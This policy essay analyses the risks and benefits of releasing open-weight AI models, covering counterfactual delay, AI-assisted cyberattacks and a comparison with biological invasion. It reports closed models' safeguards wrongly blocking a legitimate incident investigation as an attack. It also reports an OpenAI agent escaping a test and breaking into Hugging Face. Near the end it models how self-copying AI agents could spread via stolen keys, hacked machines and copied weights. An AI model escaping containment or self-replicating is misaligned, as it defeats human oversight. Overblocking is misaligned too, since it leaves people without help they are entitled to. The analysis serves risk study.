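OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is an unusually clear case because someone else published a copy while OpenAI was still withholding the original. In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, citing the danger of spam and offensive text among other reasons. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, an approach called staged release.

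In August two recent Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI held back its full model for nine months, but the staged release delayed public access to the capability by only about six. The graduates had OpenAI's paper and smaller models to work from, so a developer that had published nothing might have gained more time.

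OpenAI and its partners used the interval to study misuse and build software that detects machine-written text. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. This is more likely because the model wasn't very dangerous than because the caution worked, since no widespread abuse followed once the full version and the copy were both freely available.

Developers now stage releases mostly for commercial reasons. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. The Chinese interval gives defenders little time to prepare.

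### How far open models are behind closed ones

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Withers (2024) suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap.

The lag between closed and open models seems to have narrowed. RedMonk compares open models with the closed models of November 2025, which it considers far more useful than any earlier ones. By its account, open models matched them in either April 2026 or that summer, depending on what counts as a match, which is a lag of roughly five to nine months.

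Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, came closer to the frontier than earlier open models had. In mid-July it ranked fourth in the world on a general index of ability, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Other results, from RedMonk and CBS News, show that its position depends heavily on the kind of work.

| Ability | Kimi K3's result in summer 2026 |
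|---|---|
| General (Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index) | Fourth, behind Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | Third, about 12% behind Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Practical tasks done as an agent (Vals Index v2) | Tenth; Claude Opus 5 came first |
| Rebuilding software projects from scratch | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Moonshot |

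None of these results directly gives the gap in months, and none measures how much models help with biological weapons, where the length of the gap could matter most. Other estimates are harder to use. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price, but a model that comes that close on one benchmark can trail badly on another. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders consider their country about two years behind because it lacks computing power. A two-year gap is hard to reconcile with fourth place in the world, unless the founders were thinking of the capacity to train future models.

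Public rankings also leave out closed models that developers have not released to the public. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos from general release because it could help attackers. The gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is therefore larger than the rankings show.

### What withholding Kimi K3 would have gained

The gap between closed and open models shows how long a capability takes to become downloadable, but the delay from withholding K3 depends on when the next open model of similar ability would have appeared. Three days after Moonshot's announcement, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, described it as second only to Fable 5, and said it would publish the weights. Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July. If Alibaba would have published its weights regardless, withholding K3 would have delayed the capability by only weeks.

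But Alibaba might not have opened Qwen3.8-Max, which had been a closed model, if K3 had not been about to become free. Three days is enough time to decide to publish an existing model, though not to train a new one. Without Alibaba's release, the delay could have been months, until another developer caught up.

The answer also differs between communities. A hobbyist who can't run K3 has to wait for a much smaller model to reach the same level, whether or not Moonshot publishes. A company that rents servers could use K3 immediately, at roughly half the price of Opus 4.8. A later release also delays adoption. In the Bass model, adoption peaks a fixed time after launch, so launching four months later delays the peak by four months.

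### What a delay is worth

A delay is valuable if people use the time to prepare. In 2025, Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this period an adaptation buffer. She observed that a dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap and widespread. She argued that governments can't prevent this spread for long without intrusive controls, but that the first models give them warning and time to strengthen their defences.

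Suppose defenders need A months to prepare after the first closed model demonstrates a danger, and an open equivalent arrives L months after the closed one. If A is larger than L, people are exposed for A − L months. Withholding the open model for a further D months shortens the exposure by D or by A − L, whichever is smaller. If defenders need 10 months and the open model arrives after 6, a 4-month delay removes the exposure, and a longer delay has no further benefit. If they need 36 months, the same 4-month delay cuts the exposure from 30 months to 26.

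Against this stand the benefits that people would have had from the model in the meantime. If h is the average harm in a month of exposure and b is the benefit of a month's use, the delay is worthwhile when

h × min(D, A − L) > b × D

The calculation assumes that defenders start work when the closed model appears. If they wait until attackers have the open version, or need that version to test their defences, the delay mostly postpones the same harm.

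To estimate h, analysts need to know how much a release adds to existing dangers. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this addition marginal risk, and set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first specifies the threat, then works out how much of the risk and how many of the defences exist without open models. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily defenders could cope with the addition, and states the assumptions made. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to studies of misuse and found that most had not shown a marginal risk, because they never compared open models with closed ones or with a web search. They considered the case for marginal risk much stronger for sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made easier to produce.

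The framework fits well with counterfactual delay, since a release adds risk only until an equivalent exists. Its weakness is that the baseline shifts with each release. If each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the last, every release looks modest, but ten of them multiply the risk by about 2.6. Judging a policy towards open models, rather than a single release, therefore requires comparing a world with all ten models to a world with none.

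### Greenblatt's estimate

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made that broader comparison for biological weapons in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He estimated that open models capable of giving amateurs significant help in making such weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world that has no open models at that level and where closed models have good safeguards.

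Almost all the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt treats Covid-19, with about 30 million deaths, as a typical pandemic, and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require either an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics far worse than Covid-19. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent people want to start a pandemic. One commenter objected that terrorists have long had simpler ways of killing many people and have rarely used them.

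Even so, Greenblatt concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually seize control from humans at about 30%, and thinks open weights reduce it somewhat by letting outside researchers study capable models and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He therefore advises people worried about a takeover not to campaign against these releases, though he does not campaign for them either. His view would change for models that greatly speed up AI research, can copy themselves and survive without human help, or can help design new biological weapons.

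The answer depends largely on how useful the weights are to safety researchers. Another commenter noted that researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and preferred ones with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing smaller models, which become dangerous later than larger ones. Greenblatt replied that people do use 70-billion-parameter models and will probably move to larger ones.

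How much of Greenblatt's yearly figure can be attributed to the first developer to publish depends on how soon an equivalent release would have followed. If it would have followed in four months, the first release accounts for about 33,000 of the expected deaths, and if in a week, about 2,000. Both numbers are still enormous for a commercial decision. The possibility that others will soon publish something similar is also a reason to put more effort into measures that work whoever publishes. Greenblatt recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which he thinks could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

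### The dispute of 2026

K3's release made these arguments a political dispute. Less than a week later, the US Treasury secretary and the White House science adviser floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, along with sanctions, RedMonk reports. The administration was considering action against Chinese companies that it accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

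Technology companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the following week. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers can find more faults than one company. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and asks governments to distinguish legitimate distillation from theft.

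Google and OpenAI signed a day after the letter appeared. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban and regarded open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He added that a ban on American businesses would do nothing about misuse. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

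The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. Both oppose a general ban and would deal with distillation through targeted rules. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, particularly in biology, where someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccination programme takes years. In that case, A, as defined above, is far larger than any delay a developer could achieve by waiting, which is a reason to test a model before release and perhaps never to publish it.

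Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and many of the other signatories host these models or build products on them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to closed models. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't settle who is right about defence.

Outside the companies, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* supported the letter, arguing that policies that impede American open-weight developers would be the greatest single threat to the country's lead. Despite talk of a ban, Z.ai was still selling its models through Amazon's cloud service in October, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

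By then China had proposed restrictions of its own. Cheung and Wang had already described an emerging policy under which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. The October draft would require licences to export core technology, including weights, for certain models. It covers models that were trained on data Beijing classes as important and that either have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. The Straits Times names K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as examples of models that meet the parameter threshold.

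Such a rule could lengthen the counterfactual delay far more than one company's restraint, because it would hold back several of the most likely rivals at once. Its effect depends on how officials treat open releases. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences, so it might add only paperwork. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, before the rules are final (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The think tank CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), saw the draft as a sign that China might be moving away from its long-standing support for open models.

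### Attackers and defenders in autumn 2026

Evidence on who gains from open models came that autumn, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using agent programs designed to test a client's security, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The programs search exhaustively for weaknesses and run cheaply at scale. But none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

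The security company CrowdStrike, which signed the July letter, has seen something similar. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst, said dozens of groups increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and that older open models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many of them. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, and the agent found and exploited a common kind of database flaw within 90 minutes. Some states also benefit. In an annual report covered by ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC found that Russian hackers have been retraining open models instead of building their own.

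If older models are good enough, withholding the newest one would have prevented few of these attacks. More time might not have helped the victims either, since many had left known faults unrepaired long before the agents arrived. The evidence suggests that open models collectively make attacks cheaper, but the NCSC did not say how many attackers used them and how many used resold access. The rise in attacks also followed the spread of the agent programs, particularly one called Artex, so its timing alone doesn't show that K3 or any other summer release caused it.

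The finding may also soon be out of date. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models was changing the risk for every organisation. If open models reach that level after another five to nine months, the next wave of attacks could depend much more on when developers publish them.

Defenders also have an example. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 actions, according to Nvidia's account in Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026). Nvidia credits the model with stopping the attack, while CBS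 News mentions only the investigation.

Timing mattered here because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only about a month earlier. Had it waited until August, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model, which might not have been good enough. But the investigators needed a capable model that would not refuse to examine an attack, and a closed developer could also supply one by giving vetted security teams access with fewer safeguards, if it arranged this before an emergency.

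## Where does the comparison with biological invasion fail?

The establishment formulas count individuals. A beetle is one individual, which breeds and dies in one place, but an open-weight model has no obvious equivalent. Researchers who apply biology to AI have chosen different kinds of individual, and a result about one kind does not carry over to another. Laufer and colleagues treat each model on the Hub as an organism and the labels on its page as its DNA. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats the examples a model learns from as the individuals. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count running AI systems.

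The most useful equivalent of an individual organism, when a capability spreads among people, is probably a user or a project that depends on the model. The table applies that choice to the other terms.

| Biological term | Closest counterpart | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | A person or project that starts using the model | Poorly, because downloads count requests |
| Introduction | A release, or a copy repackaged for a new community | Yes for public uploads, no for private copying |
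| Habitat | A community with its hardware, tools and needs | Hardware yes, demand only roughly |
| Reproduction | A user persuades another, or someone makes a derivative | Derivatives partly, persuasion hardly at all |
| Death | A user gives the model up | Only where use is visible from outside |
| Mutation | Fine-tuning, merging or compression | Yes, by comparing weights, though most studies compare labels |
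| Eradication | Use ends and nobody can restore or rebuild the capability | No, because private copies are invisible |

### Copies are not founders

In the simplest formula for biological invasion, N founders have a 1 − e^N chance of establishing a population, where e is the chance that one founder's line dies out. For an open-weight model, the result depends on what counts as a founder. Suppose e is 0.95 and a company downloads a model once, then uses it to answer 50 million requests a day. The chance of establishment is 5% if N is the number of copies, but practically 100% if N is the number of requests.

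Counting users or projects makes N meaningful again, but the numbers from biology still don't transfer. Cassey and colleagues found a critical range of 10 to 100 founders in experiments, and there is no reason to expect that range to hold for users of a model.

### Files get deleted, users leave

Small animal populations often die out through bad luck, such as a season in which too few eggs hatch. A stored file is more like a bank of dormant seeds in the soil. It is lost only if someone deletes it or a disk fails, and one surviving copy is enough to restore all the others exactly. For availability, e is therefore close to zero for any model that several people have saved, and further copies add little.

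Deletions also come in batches, as when a large repackaging account disappeared from Hugging Face. The formula treats founders as independent, but copies under the same account or on the same site can all disappear at once.

People do stop using models, and *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) comes close to a census of model use. It tracked Ollama servers that their owners had left reachable from the internet, and recorded 26,087 distinct model names over 362 days. Half of the names appeared on 18 days or fewer, and 10.8% appeared on only one. But a few, including the standard names for Llama 3 and a Mistral model, appeared on 360 days. This is more direct evidence that Llama 3 itself has persisted than the figures for the whole Llama family.

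This census is still imperfect. A model stays on the list if even one server runs it, and some owners seem to set up a server and then leave it alone, so a running model may have no users. The median internet address was visible for only five days, but an address can disappear because the owner secured the server or the network gave it a new address.

Users also tend to leave for the same reason, usually a better model. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) ranked models released before 2022 by how much of their peak adoption remained in 2025, and the ten most durable were all base models. People who adopt a fine-tuned version may replace it sooner, perhaps because newer base models can do its specialised job. A release that makes many old models obsolete at once acts more like a drought than like separate accidents, so a formula that assumes each line dies out independently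 will understate the risk of losing a large group of users.

### People choose and promote models

In the formulas, whoever releases a species controls how many individuals arrive and how often, while e stays the same. Developers can also change e by improving a model, explaining it well or advertising it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, examined what popular models on the Hub have in common. Of 967,002 models that were at least six months old and 300 mebibytes in size, 66,909 (7%) had two or more likes. Within that group, they compared the top tenth by downloads with the bottom 80%. The popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to code and papers. A program given 31 such features ranked a popular model above an unpopular one about 86% of the time.

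A longer description may be a result of a model's popularity rather than its cause, because developers may write more about models that are already doing well, much as game managers restocked bird populations that were already established.

Developers can also choose where to release, whereas a stowaway insect lands wherever the ship docks. Someone who makes an adapter to fill a paid request knows that at least one person wants it, which lowers g, the chance of meeting hopeless conditions. Plant breeding may be a closer comparison than accidental invasion, since breeders also select, improve and advertise what they release.

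### Later releases learn from earlier ones

The formula for repeated introductions multiplies the chances that each one fails, which is correct only if the introductions are independent. Blackburn and colleagues accept that introductions of the same bird species, or to the same place, may not be. The dependence is stronger for models, because developers read the complaints about one release before they make the next.

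With five independent releases of ten founders each, e = 0.95 and g = 0.5, the chance that at least one release succeeds is 67%. If the developer learns from each failure, so that g falls by 0.1 after each release, from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance rises to 81%. If g instead represents a single risk common to all five releases, such as a licence that companies may not accept, they all fail together half the time and the chance of at least one success is only 46%. The number and size of the releases are the same in all three cases.

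Even if nobody adopts a model, a rival developer may also learn from it how to build one that succeeds. Under the formula, the first release would count simply as a failure.

### Changes have a direction, and families can mix

Invasive species and released models both change as they spread, but a species' mutations arise without regard to what would help it, while people who fine-tune a model usually have a purpose. This is why versions made from the same parent model tend to change in similar ways. For example, Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent–child pairs of models and found that 15% had different licences. Of those changes, 84% followed a single ordering of licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive, compared with about half if the changes were random. Some of the new licences may break the terms of the old ones.

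People can deliberately alter a model that suits nobody in a community until it suits someone there. This violates the formula's assumption that descendants have the same chance of survival as the founder.

Merging also breaks the assumption that family lines stay separate. When a line of beetles dies out, its traits are lost unless another line has them. Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers from a common starting network, each on categories the other lacked. Alone, each classifier scored about 0.50, but averaging their weights produced one that scored 0.955. Conflict between the parents, rather than distance, prevented successful merging. The merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of images the parents had learned to label differently increased.

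Averaging weights requires networks of the same shape, so it mostly combines related models. Distillation can transfer an ability between unrelated families, as when DeepSeek trained a Qwen model on R1's answers. A capability can therefore persist after every model in the family where it began is no longer used. Bacteria also transfer genes between species, so on this point models differ much more from animals than from microbes.

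Some departures from biology damage the comparison more than others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies population theory to competing lines of models, and argues that the theory can still hold despite distillation, deliberate engineering and borrowing across lines if they only speed up the search for the same goal. The theory fails more seriously when the goal changes, for instance because a model's success depends heavily on which others are in use, or because tasks change quickly. The paper considers its assumptions more plausible for controlled populations of very small models than for commercial markets. Open-weight models seem to fit those assumptions poorly, since Qwen is attractive partly because so many people already use it.

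The mathematics can transfer well when the individuals are clearly defined. Gilestro studied models trained repeatedly on one another's output, which gradually lose rare knowledge, and asked how many real examples each generation needs. In the simplest version, if m real examples join a much larger number of inherited ones, the share of the original diversity that survives is about

2m/(2m + 1)

One example preserves two thirds and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation keeps a small population from drifting too far from its neighbours. The two results can agree because training examples and migrants can both be counted. But the result for models covers what a line of models retains, not whether people adopt it.

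### What may survive in a weaker form

Repeated attempts could still be useful because communities differ. When Wu and colleagues trained their program on models from one field or type of contributor and tested it on another, its accuracy at ranking models fell by 12 to 17 percentage points on average. What correlates with popularity in one group therefore only partly predicts it in another, although these were groups of models and contributors, not users. A second version might succeed in a community where the first had no chance. This idea would be wrong if versions of similar quality nearly always either succeeded in every community or failed in every community.

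Tools and helpers could create something like an Allee effect. A beginner who is the only user of a model in a community has nobody to ask when it breaks, while the five-hundredth user can follow a guide. If so, each existing user should bring in more newcomers, or keep more from leaving, as the group grows. This hypothesis would be wrong if small groups grew as fast per user as larger ones with models of similar quality and the same access to tools. The threshold for sustained growth should also be lower for a new model that works with existing software, because its first users can get help from users of other models.

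A few repackagers may also help models spread, much as plant nurseries carry species to new gardens. But heavy use of a repackager doesn't show that the spread depends on it. If a major repackager stopped work and new models still reached home users as quickly and in as many forms, it would have been only a convenience.

These weaker claims predict only whether more communities, more helpers or fewer repackagers would make establishment more or less likely, not how many releases would guarantee it.

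### Agents that copy themselves

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging risks from AI in general with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derives three from models of populations and ecosystems as an illustration. AI agents that can start further agents would be much more like a population than downloaded weights are, so indicators based on population models would suit them better.

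Crawley and Tanaka model a population of AI agents. They count a unit only when an AI system is active and able to help add others. Copying weights or acquiring a computer doesn't add a unit by itself, so a model merely stored on a laptop doesn't count. Agents could add units by using stolen access keys to run new agents, installing open-weight models on hacked computers, copying their own weights elsewhere and running them, or recruiting agents that are already running. The population loses units when defenders shut agents down or the agents' computing budgets run out.

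First suppose that each agent works alone. An attempt succeeds with probability q and then adds κ units on average, while the population loses a fraction μ of its units over the same period. With N agents, the average gain is κqN and the average loss is μN. A population of any size therefore grows if q exceeds μ/κ.

If the agents work together on one attempt, the chance of success p can rise with their number:

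p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much extra agents help. A success adds κN units, since every agent can use the access the group has gained. The population then has a critical size

N* = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

A population below the critical size shrinks on average, and one above it grows, which is a strong Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the critical size is about 463 when 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population that could not sustain itself, though 500 copies of the same agents could. Fifty separate groups of ten would all tend to die out unless they found one another and pooled their work.

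Growth just above the threshold can be slow. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, values that fit the example, a population of 16 agents shrinks by about 5% per attempt, while one of 1,000 grows by 1% and one of 10,000 grows by 4%. Defenders might have time to react, depending on how long an attempt takes.

The critical size is also very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for one, four and 16 agents attacking known software flaws, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Across that range, the threshold in the example falls from about 1,780 agents to 88. Neither threshold is a forecast, because each fit uses three data points and the test didn't require agents to establish new agents.

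Different assumptions could remove the threshold or add a second one. The model assumes that agents never run out of computers to occupy and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. In one version where coordination becomes a burden as numbers rise, the population can grow only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 agents. The equation also tracks averages, whereas a real group below the threshold could cross it by luck, as small animal populations sometimes do.

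Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is close to takeoff. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents. They recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually under controlled conditions, measure how success changes, and re-estimate the threshold for each new model.

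Such agents fit the ecological formulas better because they reproduce by their own actions, can fail to do so, and could in principle be counted. The fit is still incomplete because agents can share discoveries instantly, and because the stored weights can be used to start new agents even after every running agent is shut down. Open-weight releases would matter mainly by determining which models an agent could install on a machine it had taken over. Small, capable models would raise κ by making more machines usable.

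### Ecologists' quarrel with the word "invasion"

Some of the comparison's problems come from ecology itself. *Logical fallacies and invasion biology* argues that "invasive" is already a metaphor and that researchers use it in incompatible ways. Some define invasive species by the harm they do, which rules out beneficial ones by definition, while others argue that some invasive species increase biodiversity. The paper prefers "non-native", but that term has problems too, since *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, a later reply to critics, contends that biologists still define a species' native range poorly.

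Military language is common in the theories of invasion biology. *Parallels and discrepancies between non‐native species introductions and human migration* lists "enemy release", "novel weapon" and "invasional meltdown" among these theories, and warns that careless terms can lead to misplaced fear and bad policy. The Undark opinion article *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk* cites researchers Cynthia Taylor and Bryan Dewsbury, who object that such metaphors blur the line between facts and values and encourage militaristic responses.

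Most invasion biologists still think the harm is real, and loaded language does not make the field's measurements wrong. *The impacts of biological invasions* acknowledges evidence that the habit of opening papers by stressing harm may have influenced how researchers interpreted studies of competition, though this language has become less common. It also describes "invasion denialism", in which critics go beyond academic argument and reject solid evidence by cherry-picking data or accusing experts of bias.

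Undark also quotes the ecologist Laura Meyerson, who says her field's frameworks were made for introduced organisms, not people. She was objecting to comparisons with human migration, but her definition of a biological invasion is also hard to apply to AI. It requires a species to come from outside its native range, and a model published worldwide on one day has no native range. Establishment also doesn't imply harm. A Vietnamese chat model and an adapter for impersonating an actress could spread in the same way, and calling both invasions would hide the difference in harm, which matters most to a regulator. The word would be especially misleading for Chinese models, because it would suggest hostility before anyone had examined what they do.
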